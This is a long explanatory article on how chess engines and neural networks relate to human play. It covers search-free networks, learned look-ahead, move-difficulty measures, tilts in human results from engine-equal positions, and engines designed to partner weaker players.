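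In 174 blitz games against people on Lichess, the network earned a rating of 2895, above the 2730 of the median grandmaster there. Against other programs it reached only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, that people resign lost positions that programs would play on, and that programs punish tactical mistakes more severely. Chess masters who reviewed its games found that most of its losses to programs each came from a single tactical blunder. In one game its bishop took a pawn on h3, and White trapped the bishop by advancing a pawn to g4, then captured it.

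Other weaknesses arise because the network evaluates each position without any record of the earlier ones. It can't detect when a position is about to occur for the third time, which allows a draw. It can also delay a win by switching from one winning plan to another, because every forced mate and every advantage above about 13 pawns falls into the same top band of winning chances. Ruoss and colleagues therefore let Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all five had a winning chance above 99%. This means the rating of 2895 depends partly on search, although only in games that the network had practically won.

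### Search-free networks in 2026

The network that Monroe and colleagues trained for Leela learned from the results of Leela's search instead. When it played the move it rated most probable, it reached 2374, compared with 2299 for DeepMind's network on the same scale, and used less than 2% of the computation. It reached 2466 when it evaluated the position after each legal move and picked the best. The second method looks one half-move ahead, so there is no sharp boundary between no search and a little search.

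Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, trained the same network further by having it play itself without search. Their best version gained about 17 points (±8). They avoid calling such networks grandmasters because the only evidence from games against people comes from online blitz and a five-game exhibition against a player rated 2100. Nobody has tested the networks in slow games, where only the human player can use the extra time to calculate.

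As a rough estimate, the newer network's two versions would rate about 2970 and 3060 in Lichess blitz if it kept its lead over DeepMind's network in games against people. Magnus Carlsen is rated 3121 in Carlson's Lichess data. A network playing by recognition alone may therefore come close to the best human blitz players, but there is no evidence that it is much stronger than they are.

### The same network with and without search

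Ruoss and colleagues also ran AlphaZero and Leela with their search switched off. All the ratings below come from one tournament:

| Network | Most probable move | Best position after one half-move | Search with 400 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela, 2024 version | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Search added 693 Elo points to AlphaZero's policy network and 566 to Leela's. At a gap of 566 Elo, Leela without search would score about four points in a hundred games against Leela with search.

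But 400 visits make a small tree. If the search tried two moves at every step, it would use up its visits within eight half-moves. The search can go deeper where one line stands out, but most lines must be short. A person still couldn't copy it, because Leela made all 400 visits in only about 0.12 seconds. This suggests that people struggle with the number of lines at least as much as with their length.

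*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports that a newer program of the AlphaZero type is rated 1658 without search and 3251 with 100,000 searches per move, on the program's own benchmark scale. Those 100,000 searches take less than five seconds on a home computer's graphics card. Most of the gain came from the first 10,000 searches, which added 1,456 points, while the next 90,000 added only 137.

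### Look-ahead inside the network

A network may do some calculation internally even when it plays without search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) found signs of this in Leela's policy network. The researchers took puzzles and changed each board slightly so that the winning move no longer worked. They then copied the network's activations for one square from the changed board to the original. If the winning move's probability fell, the network had been using information stored at that square. The square where the player's next move would land, after the opponent's reply, was among those with the largest effect.

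*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found traces in a chess network of moves up to seven half-moves ahead, though the traces of the furthest moves were faint. The network also seemed to consider more than one line. How far ahead it looked depended strongly on the type of puzzle.

The result of this look-ahead does not always decide the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would play if it stopped after each layer, and collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer ranked the winning move first but the final output did not. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87% of them, and in 68% the network chose a quiet move instead. When the researchers altered the activations so that the network put less weight on the opponent's threats, it solved 72% of these puzzles.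 A preference for safe moves, which is sensible in most games, had apparently overridden the right answer. With search, Leela gave the winning move an average of 93% of its visits on these puzzles.

### Is a move chosen without search easier to follow?

A player may need a long line to justify a move that a search-free network found without one. The network gives a probability or a winning chance but no principal variation, so a player checking the move has less to start from than with Stockfish. The player also has more reason to check, because search-free networks make more tactical mistakes.

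A player who copies the network's move may also find it harder to play on, because the network has no plan that carries over to the next move. In one game, DeepMind's network captured a knight with a rook and rated its own side as better. Stockfish did not, and one move later the network's evaluation matched Stockfish's. The network still won, but a player who had copied the capture would not have known how to continue.

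Researchers can recover some of the reasons for a network's moves from inside the network. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) split the activations of a Leela network into features. Many of these respond to something a player would recognise, such as a square where the enemy queen threatens mate. Three chess players rated how consistently each feature responded to the same thing. One type of feature averaged 4.15 out of 5, compared with 2.05 for the network's ordinary neurons.

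Lin and colleagues used these features to study a position in which White can mate at once by taking the h7 pawn with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of only 29%, compared with 36% for a pawn capture on g7. They traced the low probability to features that put too much weight on a defence involving the pawn on g2. This explains the network's choice, but the choice was a mistake, and explaining it took a detailed investigation of one position.

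The masters who reviewed DeepMind's network enjoyed its style. One said "it feels more enjoyable than playing a normal engine". The network often sacrifices pieces for long-term pressure and picks moves that set the opponent difficult problems, even when they are not quite the best. The masters thought this would make it useful for preparing openings, since professionals now look for slightly inferior moves that opponents will find hard to answer. However, such moves are not necessarily simple for the player who makes them.

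### Matilda: which moves do strong players calculate?

Carlson's program Matilda combines Maia-3's predictions with Stockfish's evaluations in an attempt to separate recognition from calculation in people. Stockfish evaluates only the 16 moves to which Maia-3 assigns the highest probabilities, and a small network then adjusts those probabilities.

Maia-3's top 16 moves included the move played in 99.9% of decisions by players rated 2500 to 2800 on Lichess, and in 99.7% above 3000. This is a loose test, since 16 moves are often half the legal moves. But across all players above 2500, the top five included the move played 95% of the time. Strong players therefore rarely choose a move that a model without search ranks low.

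Carlson scores a model by the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the move played, so lower is better. The second column below shows how much Matilda reduced this figure compared with Maia-3. The third comes from a pair of models trained on less data, identical except that only one of them received Stockfish's evaluations:

| Lichess rating | Matilda's improvement | Improvement due to Stockfish in the paired test |
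|---|---|---|
| 2500–2600 | 0.5% | Not tested |
| 2600–2700 | 0.6% | Not tested |
| 2700–2800 | 0.6% | Not tested |
| 2800–2900 | 4.3% | 2.3% |
| 2900–3000 | 11.9% | 5.1% |
| Above 3000 | 21.9% | 9.6% |

For players rated above 3000, the typical probability of the move played rose from 31% to 40%. The paired model without Stockfish improved on Maia-3 by only about 0.5% in each of the top three rating bands, so extra training on elite games explains little of the improvement.

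Most positions from players below 2800 had no engine evaluation that could have helped, so the table does not show that players start calculating at that rating. Stockfish evaluated all positions from players above 2800, only those from rapid games (which are longer than blitz) between 2500 and 2800, and none below 2500. Rapid games supplied 2.7% of the decisions at 2700 to 2800, where Matilda's improvement was 6.8% in rapid and 0.4% in blitz. Part of that difference arises because Maia-3 learned only from blitz.

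Carlson thinks strong players recognise a few candidate moves and then calculate to choose among them. The best evidence comes from positions where Maia-3's top move was at least 100 centipawns worse than the best candidate. Players above 2800 avoided Maia-3's move 69% of the time, and those above 3000 did so 83% of the time. These positions were 5% of the decisions in the paired test but accounted for about a third of the improvement from Stockfish's evaluations.

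These players may have calculated why the favourite fails or recognised it at once. Maia-3 is a poor guide to what the very best players recognise, because its training gave all players rated above 2600 combined no more weight than a single 100-point band lower down. Stockfish's evaluations would improve its predictions in either case, so a better test would replace them with evaluations from a strong search-free network. If the predictions improved as much, better recognition could explain the result.

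A deeper search hardly helped. When Carlson switched to evaluations from a search that took 15 times as long, the improvement stayed the same for players rated 2800 to 3000 and rose by about two percentage points for those above 3000. A fairly short search usually finds what these players see and Maia-3 misses.

In Go, Carlson found that search evidence improved predictions by 1.8% for professionals in 2014 and 2015 and by 2.2% for professionals in 2025. The two figures are close, so memorised engine moves are unlikely to be the main cause of the improvement. For strong amateurs the improvement was about zero, but the search had scored only about a third of their candidate moves, compared with all of them for the professionals.

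### Where search changes the choice

Long forced sequences cause search-free networks the most trouble. Miłosz and colleagues tested Monroe's network on forced mates, counting one as solved only if every move kept the mate on schedule:

| Moves to mate | Solved without search |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% |
| 3 | 92.6% |
| 4 | 77.2% |
| 5 | 58.0% |

A longer mate gives the network more chances to go wrong, but that explains only part of the decline. If the errors were spread evenly over the moves, its accuracy per move would still fall from 99.9% in a mate in one to about 90% in a mate in five.

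Most positions in a game are not like this. Miłosz and colleagues also trained a version of the network only on puzzles. It solved 96.8% of a test set, up from 93.9%, but its playing strength fell by 258 points. Recognition also works in some positions with no forced win to calculate. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) shows a Leela network finding the only move that keeps a fortress, a defensive set-up that the stronger side cannot break.

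Matilda's predictions of human moves show a similar pattern. It improved on Maia-3 by 5.7% for knight moves that attack a queen or rook and 4.1% for checks, but by 1.6% for quiet pawn moves and 0.8% for castling. The improvement was close to zero for moves that give mate, which Maia-3 already predicts well. A strong player can therefore trust recognition for most quiet moves, and gains most from calculating when a natural move may have a tactical refutation or a sacrifice may work.

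## What an engine's evaluation leaves out: two measurements on human games

A player who wants to save calculation for the positions that need it can't identify them from an engine's evaluation. At +40, White may have five moves that keep the advantage, or only one that keeps it and thirty that lose it. Two researchers have tried to measure what the evaluation leaves out. Marc Barthelemy, a physicist, used the engine's output to estimate how hard its main line is to follow. Park looked at how human games turn out when the engine evaluates the position as equal.

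### The gap and the entropy of a line

Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, analysed about 9,500 positions from 100 games at the 2023 World Rapid Championship. He starts from the gap, the difference in evaluation between the best move and the second-best, which he writes as Δ. He assumes that a player's chance of choosing the best move over the second-best depends on the gap and on a number Δ₀ that stands for the player's skill:

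chance of the best move = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/Δ₀))

The chance is 50% if the two moves are equally good, 73% if the gap between them equals Δ₀, and 95% if the gap is three times Δ₀. So Δ₀ is roughly the smallest difference the player can notice. The formula ignores every move ranked below the second.

A principal variation is a chain of such choices. Barthelemy follows it for eight half-moves, multiplies the eight chances together and expresses the result in bits:

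entropy = −log₂(p₁ × p₂ × … × p₈)

Each half-move adds 1 bit if the two best moves are equal and almost nothing if the best is far ahead of the second, so a line carries at most 8 bits. The opponent's replies count too, because anyone thinking the line through has to predict them. Barthelemy considers 4 bits manageable, since that amounts to 16 equally likely outcomes, and counts lines above 4 bits as difficult.

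Barthelemy set Δ₀ at 10 centipawns for experts, 50 for intermediate players and 100 for beginners. With these values, beginners' lines carried 6 to 7 bits on average throughout the game, while experts' lines started at around 4 bits and then fell. The evaluation was within 100 centipawns of equality in 64% of the positions, and experts' lines were most likely to exceed 4 bits when the evaluation was close to zero. He concludes that engine evaluations often have "limited practical value" for people.

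However, all three sets of figures come from the same elite games, in which no beginner played, and differ only in Δ₀. A larger Δ₀ automatically raises the entropy of every line. A line in which every gap was between 18 and 38 centipawns would have an entropy of 6 to 7 bits at the beginner's Δ₀. The result therefore mainly shows that gaps in top-level games are often much smaller than a pawn.

### Where the three skill levels come from

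Barthelemy took only the order of magnitude of Δ₀, 10 for experts and 100 for beginners, from Chacoma and Billoni's *Emergent Complexity in the Decision-Making Process of Chess Players* (2024). They compared 3,000 games from world and European championships with 3,000 Lichess games between players with an average rating below 1500. Both groups found the best move more often as the gap grew, and the rate rose faster for the championship players. This supports the general shape of Barthelemy's formula. He reports that varying the values of Δ₀ gives similar results.

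The same data suggest that a Δ₀ of 10 overstates the accuracy of even elite players. After the first ten moves, the eventual winners of the championship games found the best move a little over 90% of the time when the gap was above average. The average gap was probably about 50 centipawns, judging by the curve Chacoma and Billoni fitted. Barthelemy's formula predicts that an expert would find the best move more than 99% of the time at any gap above 46 centipawns.

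*Statistical analysis of chess games* (Barthelemy, 2023) examines one such miss, White's 13th move in the second game of the 2023 world championship match between Ding Liren and Ian Nepomniachtchi. Capturing a pawn on c5 would have left White at +19, and the second-best move, a short advance of the b-pawn, at −58. With a gap of 77, the formula gives an expert a 99.95% chance of preferring the capture. Ding instead pushed his e-pawn, which scored −65, and lost in 29 moves. One miss can't refute a probability, but a move can evidently be much better than the rest and still be hard to see.

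A large gap can also mean that the move is obvious, so the gap alone doesn't distinguish easy moves from hard ones. In a 1963 game between Pal Benko and Paul Keres, the gap first became large when White captured a knight and Black had to recapture. It was large again at Black's 24th move, when a surprising knight retreat was 140 centipawns better than exchanging queens. Keres found both moves, but only the second needed a world-class player.

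### Hard to find and cheap to miss

A bigger problem is that when the gap between the best and second-best moves is small, the best move is hard to identify, but missing it loses little. Barthelemy did not calculate how much a miss loses. The following figures come from a separate calculation that uses his formula with Δ₀ = 100 and assumes the player chooses the second-best move whenever they miss the best. The expected loss is the gap multiplied by the chance of missing the best move.

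| Gap in centipawns | Chance of the best move | Entropy in bits | Expected loss in centipawns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 0.93 | 4.8 |
| 50 | 62% | 0.68 | 19 |
| 130 | 79% | 0.35 | 28 |
| 300 | 95% | 0.07 | 14 |

The first position is the hardest of the four when measured by entropy, but the beginner loses least there. The expected loss is greatest at a gap of about 128 centipawns, where the player still misses the best move fairly often and loses more than a pawn each time.

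The contrast grows over a whole line. If all eight gaps are 10 centipawns, the entropy is 7.4 bits, and the beginner has a 0.6% chance of predicting the whole line. If all eight are 130, the entropy is 2.8 bits and the chance is 15%. But the beginner plays only four of the eight half-moves, and would lose on average about 19 centipawns in the first line and 111 in the second. This assumes that the gaps stay the same after a miss. They won't exactly, but the difference is large enough that it would remain even if these estimates were off by a good deal.

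Entropy is therefore a reasonable guide to how soon a game will leave the engine's printed line, which is useful to someone thinking of memorising that line. It is a poor guide to whether the player can play on well, because leaving the line hardly matters if doing so loses only 10 centipawns.

A small gap doesn't guarantee an easy position either. If a player's three most natural moves score +40, +40 and −300, the gap is zero, and the formula adds 1 bit for the choice between two equally good moves. The formula leaves out the third move, which is the dangerous one, so a player has to look further down the engine's list to see it.

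### What long thinks can show

Barthelemy (2025) has since defended the gap as a measure of difficulty, using data on thinking times. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* examines about 3,300 moves from Lichess blitz games by players rated at least 2000. The players thought longest when the gap was around 10 centipawns and moved faster as it grew. Barthelemy takes this as support for setting Δ₀ at 10 for experts, but concedes that any choice is "necessarily somewhat arbitrary". But the paper's rule for adjusting Δ₀ to a player's rating gives 46 for a player rated 2000.

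Thinking times show that players find close choices hard to settle, as the formula assumes, but not that they choose badly. In *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality*, Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2020) studied more than 100,000 moves from about 2,000 slow games between professionals. They measured complexity by how long an engine needed to search a position to a fixed depth. In more complex positions, the professionals thought longer and their moves differed in quality more often from those of an engine of similar strength, but the moves were not systematically worse.

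In the Chess960 paper, Barthelemy also corrects the name of the measure. He writes that it is the amount of information needed to pick out the best move at each step, "not an entropy of a probability distribution". He also counts the bits separately for White's and Black's decisions. Over the first ten moves from the ordinary starting position, White's decisions required 5.4 bits and Black's 5.8. Across all 960 starting arrangements, the difference in bits between the two sides was almost unrelated to the engine's evaluation, with a correlation of about 0.15. If that difference affects results, two positions with the same evaluation could favour different sides when people play them, but Barthelemy didn't compare the difference with the results of any games.

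### How often the second move is nearly as good

For someone looking for a simpler move, the distribution of gaps is more useful than the entropy because it shows how often a player who doesn't like the engine's first choice has another of similar strength. Chacoma and Billoni found that in the championship games, the share of gaps of size Δ falls roughly as Δ^−1.35 up to about 1,000 centipawns. In a 2023 paper, Barthelemy found a steeper fall, Δ^−1.84, in about 200 games, half of them between engines. He left out exchanges of pieces, where the recapture is usually forced.

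Neither paper reports the share of gaps below a given margin, but the fitted curves imply one if they hold from 1 to 1,000 centipawns. The second column gives the cost of losing that many centipawns from an equal position, on the Lichess curve:

| Second-best move within | Cost in percentage points | Share of positions, Chacoma and Billoni | Share without exchanges, Barthelemy |
|---|---|---|---|
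| 10 centipawns | 0.9 | 61% | 86% |
| 30 centipawns | 2.8 | 76% | 95% |
| 50 centipawns | 4.6 | 82% | 97% |
| 100 centipawns | 9.1 | 88% | 98% |

The figures in the last column are probably too high. Their curve would make half of all gaps 2 centipawns or less, but Barthelemy describes a gap of about 10 as typical. Both columns omit exact ties. According to *Four Data Science Curveballs*, another move has the same value as the engine's first choice in 8 to 10% of positions.

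Even on the lower figures, strong players have a second move within 30 centipawns of the best in about three-quarters of positions. In about one position in eight, the second-best move is worse by more than a pawn, so a player who can't handle the best move has no comparable alternative. These shares come from elite games. Large gaps were more common in games between players rated below 1500, and most common in games of random moves.

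Chacoma and Billoni infer that good players steer towards positions with small gaps because an opponent is then more likely to miss the best move. This would be an odd strategy, since the opponent loses so little by missing the best move there. A simpler explanation is that a blunder often leaves the opponent with a single move that punishes it, so games with more blunders have more large gaps.

A margin of 10 centipawns is also close to the smallest difference the engine can reliably measure. In the Chess960 study, Stockfish 17.1 rated the ordinary starting position at +39 centipawns after a search to depth 15 and +28 at depth 30. The errors for two moves in the same position may partly cancel, but a move rated 10 centipawns lower in a quick search may still turn out to be the better one.

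### Do engine-equal positions give equal results?

The gap does not measure which side will do better in practice. To measure this, Park used Lichess games from October 2025. Each of his 1,661 positions had appeared in at least 1,000 sampled games from the first half of the month, and Stockfish 18 still rated them all within 10 centipawns of zero after a search to depth 28. The positions came up 16.1 million times in nine million games played by more than a million accounts. Leela also rated all but one of them close to equal.

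The raw results would be misleading, because the players on one side of a popular position may be stronger. A rating difference has a large effect on the score to expect from a given evaluation. According to *depth of satisficing* (2015), it shifts the whole curve from evaluation to expected score, whereas the curve for two equally weak players is only slightly flatter than for two strong ones. Park therefore estimated an expected score for every game from the two ratings and the time control. In blitz between equally rated players, White scores 51.5%, and each extra 100 rating points adds about 10 percentage points when the ratings are close.

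Suppose the players with White in some position are rated 40 points higher than their opponents on average. They should score about 55.5%. If they actually score 58%, the position has a skew of 2.5 percentage points towards White. Skew is Park's term for the average difference between the actual and expected results.

A tilt in one set of games could be due to chance or to a few accounts that played many of the games. To test this, Park randomly divided the accounts into two groups and kept only games between players in the same group. He estimated the rating correction from the first group and applied it unchanged to the second. He then compared each position only with others from the same opening, so that a generally favourable opening could not produce the result.

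The slope between the two groups was 0.69, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 0.74. If White scored 2 points above the opening's average from a position in the first group, White scored about 1.4 points above it in the second. A slope of zero would have meant the tilts were noise. When Park shuffled the second group's results among positions from the same opening, none of 1,000 shuffles came close to 0.69.

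Random error in the first measurement pulls the slope towards zero, so 0.69 underestimates the true agreement. For the 150 most popular positions, which have the most games and the least noise, the slope was 0.94. When Park compared all of October 2025 with all of June 2026, it was 0.90. It stayed near 1 when he used only June games between players who had not appeared in the October data.

### How large the tilts are

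The typical tilt is just under two percentage points, which is too small to notice in a handful of games. In 71 positions, the tilt was in the same direction in both groups and at least 5 percentage points in each, about what a 50-point rating advantage is worth. Some of these are sharp positions from gambits, and others are quiet positions with no immediate tactics, including one from the Advance variation of the Caro-Kann defence.

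Differences in evaluation within the 10-centipawn band account for only about 2% of the variation between positions from the same opening. A deeper search put 267 of the 1,661 positions outside the band, but removing them changed the slope only from 0.69 to 0.67.

The side to move is another possible cause. Regan, Biswas and Zhou, in *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, found that at almost any evaluation, people score 2 to 3% less when it is their turn than when it is the opponent's. Computers hardly show the effect, which suggests that for people, having to move is partly a chance to make a mistake. The effect is similar in size to Park's typical tilt, but the slope barely changed when he added the side to move to his rating correction.

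Barthelemy's gap between the first and second moves doesn't pick out the tilted positions either. Park found that it did not differ reliably between the 71 strongly tilted positions and the others. He also calculated an entropy for each position from the engine's scores for its top four moves. It was lower in the tilted positions, which means that the positions where one side most clearly underperformed tended to have fewer good moves. This fits the expected-loss calculation better than the idea that many close alternatives make a position hard. The effect was modest, though, and the entropy did not predict the size of the tilt in ordinary positions.

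### Harder positions or better-prepared opponents?

Players disadvantaged by a tilt also take longer to move. In the strongly tilted positions, the disadvantaged side spent an average of 4.2 seconds on its next move and the favoured side 2.5 seconds, after adjusting for the time control and the stage of the game. The disadvantaged side was also more than twice as likely to think for a long time. Most of the difference remained when Park compared each player's speed with their usual speed, so it isn't only due to slow players ending up in bad positions.

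Extra thinking time suggests that the position is harder for the side that takes it. But the favoured side moved faster than players in comparable positions without a tilt, who took 3.2 seconds, so it may have been playing moves prepared at home. Someone who regularly plays a gambit knows the usual replies, while the opponent may be seeing the position for the first time. Either a harder position or a better-prepared opponent would make one side think longer and score worse.

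Park's design cannot separate them. Splitting the accounts doesn't help, because both groups include players who have studied the gambit they play. Comparing positions within an opening removes the advantage of knowing that opening, but not the advantage of knowing a particular line in it. When Park also adjusted for players who regularly do better or worse than their ratings predict, the slope fell from 0.68 to 0.53, so some of the tilt may depend on who reaches a position. He has registered a follow-up experiment that will assign players to positions at random, which should show how much of the tilt comes from the position itself.

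The answer affects how useful these tilts are for choosing a move. If a position is easier for White to play, any White player can benefit by entering it. But if White does well there because most White players have studied it, a player who enters it on an engine's advice will not get those extra points without studying it too.

### Two measures of "nearly as strong"

A move is nearly as strong as the best by an engine's standard if the evaluation would hardly change with engine-quality play afterwards, and by a population of players' standard if they score nearly as well after it. Park's data allow a rough conversion between the two. On the Lichess curve, a typical tilt of 1.8 percentage points corresponds to about 20 centipawns. In Park's own games, where small differences in evaluation affected results less, it corresponds to about 34, with wide uncertainty.

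Suppose that White can choose between two moves that lead to positions like Park's:

| Move | Engine's evaluation | Expected score from the evaluation | Human tilt | Expected score in human games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +10 | 50.9% | −2 points | 48.9% |
| B | −10 | 49.1% | +2 points | 51.1% |

The engine rates A 20 centipawns higher, but B is ahead by more than 2 points on past human results. This example is invented and treats the whole tilt as a property of the position, but its tilts are of ordinary size. When two moves are within about 20 centipawns, the engine's order is weak evidence of which one will score better for people. A gap of 200 centipawns is much stronger evidence, because it is worth nearly 18 points on the Lichess curve and only four of the 1,661 positions had tilts above 10 points in both groups.

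The human measure depends on which players' games are used. Players rated below 1500 and those rated above 1800 tended to do well from the same positions, but the rank correlation between their tilts was only 0.40. Much of the disagreement is noise from smaller samples. Three-quarters of the data came from blitz, and there were too few slow games to test whether the tilts persist when players have time to think.

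It is also available only for positions that enough people have reached. Park's positions all occur within about the first ten moves, and most later positions have never appeared in another game. An engine weakened to the player's rating can play such a position out many times, but it may score better than people would. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) compared an engine set to a rating of 1500 with Lichess players of about that rating, and found that the engine scored more points from the same advantage. To estimate human results, the study subtracts 0.08 points per game from the engine's. That correction is an average over many positions, so it can't show which of two moves a person will handle better. Away from the opening, players have to rely on a forecast from a model of human play or on their own judgement.

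## Tag-team chess: engines built to leave a weaker partner a playable position

Barthelemy concluded from his entropy figures that engine evaluations need adapting for less-skilled players. Hamade and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, had already adapted the moves themselves. They built engines that share a game with a much weaker partner and take that partner's mistakes into account. They call this skill-compatibility and argue that it is distinct from playing strength. Their engines lost to Leela in ordinary chess but beat teams led by Leela. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, tested a related idea with 20 human players.

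### Two team games

In the first game, stochastic tag team, each side has a strong partner and a weak one, and a coin flip before each move determines which of them plays it. A plan that needs five exact moves in a row is risky, because the strong partner plays all five only once in 32 times. If the strong partner always finds the right move and the weak partner finds it half the time, the team plays all five correctly with a probability of 0.75^5, or about 24%.

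The second game is hand and brain, which is popular with chess streamers. One partner, the brain, names a type of piece, and the other, the hand, picks a move with a piece of that type. In the starting position, "knight" leaves the hand four moves and "pawn" leaves sixteen. The hand "may or may not realize" which move the brain has in mind, according to Chess.com's *Hand And Brain*. In an example there, the brain says "queen", and the hand can give checkmate by moving to a7 or b7, but moving to c7 gives stalemate, which is a draw. People usually make the stronger player the brain, and Hamade and colleagues did the same.

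A brain that names the piece it would move itself may do badly. Suppose its best move is a knight move that gives the team a 65% chance of winning. The hand finds that move 40% of the time and otherwise plays a knight move that gives a 35% chance. Saying "knight" then gives the team a 47% chance (0.4 × 65 + 0.6 × 35). If the bishop moves that the hand is likely to choose all give about 55%, saying "bishop" is better.

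The weak partner on both teams was a version of Maia, the network that imitates human players. The strong partner was Leela on one team and an adapted agent on the other, so any lasting difference in results had to come from the strong partners.

### Three ways to allow for a weak partner

Hamade and colleagues built three kinds of adapted agent. The first, TREE, searches a tree of continuations as Leela does, but uses the human model to predict the weak players' moves, so less of its search goes to brilliant continuations that Maia would never play.

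The second, EXP, looks only a short way ahead and averages over who might move next. In the tag-team game, the opponents' reply may come from their strong or their weak partner, and so may the team's own next move. That makes four equally likely cases. With invented winning chances for two candidate moves, the calculation looks like this:

| Opponents' reply | Team's next move | After a sharp move | After a solid move |
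|---|---|---|---|
| Strong partner | Strong partner | 60% | 55% |
| Strong partner | Weak partner | 35% | 53% |
| Weak partner | Strong partner | 66% | 58% |
| Weak partner | Weak partner | 41% | 56% |
| Average | | 50.5% | 55.5% |

An ordinary engine uses only the first row, so it plays the sharp move. EXP plays the solid move because its own partner's mistakes would lose 25 points in the sharp position but only two in the solid one.

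The third agent, ATT, learns which moves lead to wins for the pair by playing the team game repeatedly with the weak partner on its side. AlphaZero learned chess in much the same way, except that every player in its training games was as strong as it was.

### Weaker engines that win more team games

Against teams led by Leela, the best adapted agents scored about 66% in tag team and 60% in hand and brain. They can't have won these games by being stronger at chess, because the adapted agents lost most of their ordinary games against Leela. One of them scored less than 1%, a deficit of about 800 Elo points or more.

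Hamade and colleagues also tested whether a weak partner simply does better with a teammate who plays in a similar way. They made Maia the senior partner as well, so that both members of the team played like people. These teams scored only 7.5% and 27.5% against teams led by Leela. A good teammate therefore needs great chess strength as well as some idea of what the partner will do with the position.

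The results clearly show that the best move for a strong player can be the wrong one for a team. They don't yet show that the adapted agents played simpler moves, because knowing how weak players err can help in two ways.

### Helping a partner and tricking an opponent

An agent can help its partner by leaving positions the partner will handle well, and it can trick the weak player on the other team by leaving positions that player will handle badly. In the example above, the sharp move is better for tricking, since it gains six points when the weak opponent replies, while the solid move gains three. An agent that only tricks would average the first and third rows and choose the sharp move, 63% to 56.5%. One that only helps would average the first two rows and choose the solid move, 54% to 47.5%.

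Hamade and colleagues built two reduced versions of EXP for the tag-team game, one that only tricks and one that only helps. The gains and Elo figures below follow from their scores:

| Version of EXP | Score against Leela's team | Gain over 50% | Equivalent Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only helps | 57.0% | 7.0 points | 49 |
| Only tricks | 62.5% | 12.5 points | 89 |
| Full version | 66.5% | 16.5 points | 119 |

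The two separate gains add up to 19.5 points, three more than the full version gained, so helping and tricking partly overlap or interfere with each other. Helping adds 7 points by itself but only 4 to an agent that already tricks. On these figures, helping accounts for between a quarter and two-fifths of the full gain, and tricking for the rest.

Only the gain from helping the weaker partner supports the case for simpler moves, because a move that confuses the opponent may leave a position that confuses the partner too. A manageable position also helps a player against any opponent, while tricks stop working against opponents strong enough to see through them.

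Not every good result in hand and brain came from helping the partner, either. Hamade and colleagues estimated how much the brain's choices saved the team, and the figure for TREE was negative. A program can apparently take its partner into account and win more often without making that partner's task easier.

Seven points is a modest gain, and it is hard to say how much of it a person taking advice could expect. In tag team, after the strong partner moves, the weak partner has to play the team's next three moves alone only one time in eight. Someone who gets a single suggestion from an engine has to play the rest of the game alone, so a position they can't handle would do more damage. But the strong partner in tag team chooses about half of the team's moves, and the seven points come from all of them together, so a single helpful suggestion in an ordinary position would be worth much less.

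### Partners with other weaknesses

The agents adapt to particular mistakes, so Hamade and colleagues also varied the weak partner. With 23 models of individual players as partners, the median score was 53.3%, a lead of only about 23 Elo points.

The approach failed with a weakened Stockfish, possibly because no choice of position can protect a partner that blunders more or less at random. Hamade and colleagues' agents have to predict which positions their partner will handle badly, and the first Maia study found that weakened engines are poor substitutes for people in this respect. If this explanation is right, "a weak partner" is too vague a description to design for. Two players with the same rating may need different moves, because one misses knight forks and the other can't win rook endings.

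### Interpretable means that a partner can follow it up

Hamade and colleagues also propose that, in their team games, an action be defined as interpretable if and only if a weaker agent can follow it up effectively. This definition is attractive given the problems with verbal explanations, because researchers can test it by letting the weaker agent play on and counting the results. Nobody has to judge whether a reason sounds convincing, and a fluent but false commentary gains no credit.

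Following a move involves four abilities: finding it, checking it, explaining it, and playing on well after it. The definition covers only the last, which tag team tests fairly directly. Hand and brain tests something closer to finding, because the weak partner has to work out the move from a hint. Neither game tests whether the partner could check or explain the move.

A player can have either of these abilities without the other. If an engine wins a queen by a deep combination, nearly any club player can win the game from there, even one who doesn't understand why the combination worked. By the definition, the last move of the combination is therefore interpretable. The grandmaster who easily explained AlphaZero's quiet queen move but found its later pawn sacrifice unnatural may have understood the queen move without being able to follow it up well.

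The team scores are an even looser measure of interpretability than the definition. An agent that only tricks its opponents scores 62.5%, although its partner may understand its moves no better than Leela's. The 57% from helping the partner is the relevant result for interpretability in the paper's sense.

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, apply nearly the same test to language models that write out their reasoning before answering. They gave weaker models the first part of a stronger model's reasoning and measured how often those models then solved the problem. Across 12 strong models, this measure had a weak negative correlation with accuracy (−0.39), and the most accurate model ranked eleventh on it.

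In this study, the counterpart of the won queen is an answer that the strong model has already stated, which a weak model can copy without using any of the reasoning. When Roytburg and colleagues counted only the parts before the answer first appeared, the ranking of the strong models stayed broadly the same. They also found that reasoning that weak models could continue was somewhat easier for those models to verify in mathematics and logic, but the link was weaker for factual questions.

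### People as the hand

In hand and brain chess, a person playing the hand can move the piece that the brain names without knowing why the brain chose it. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025), 21 club players with ratings from 400 to 2200 played this game with Maia, set to a rating of 1500. They could choose before each move whether to be the hand or the brain, and nobody told them what program their partner was or how well it played.

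One player, acting as the hand for Maia, wondered, "why does it want me to move that piece?", and thought there might be a deeper reason. Another kept relying on Maia because they thought it might see further. Maia was only imitating a 1500-rated player, so there may have been no deeper reason. A third player decided that Maia was making bad moves on purpose.

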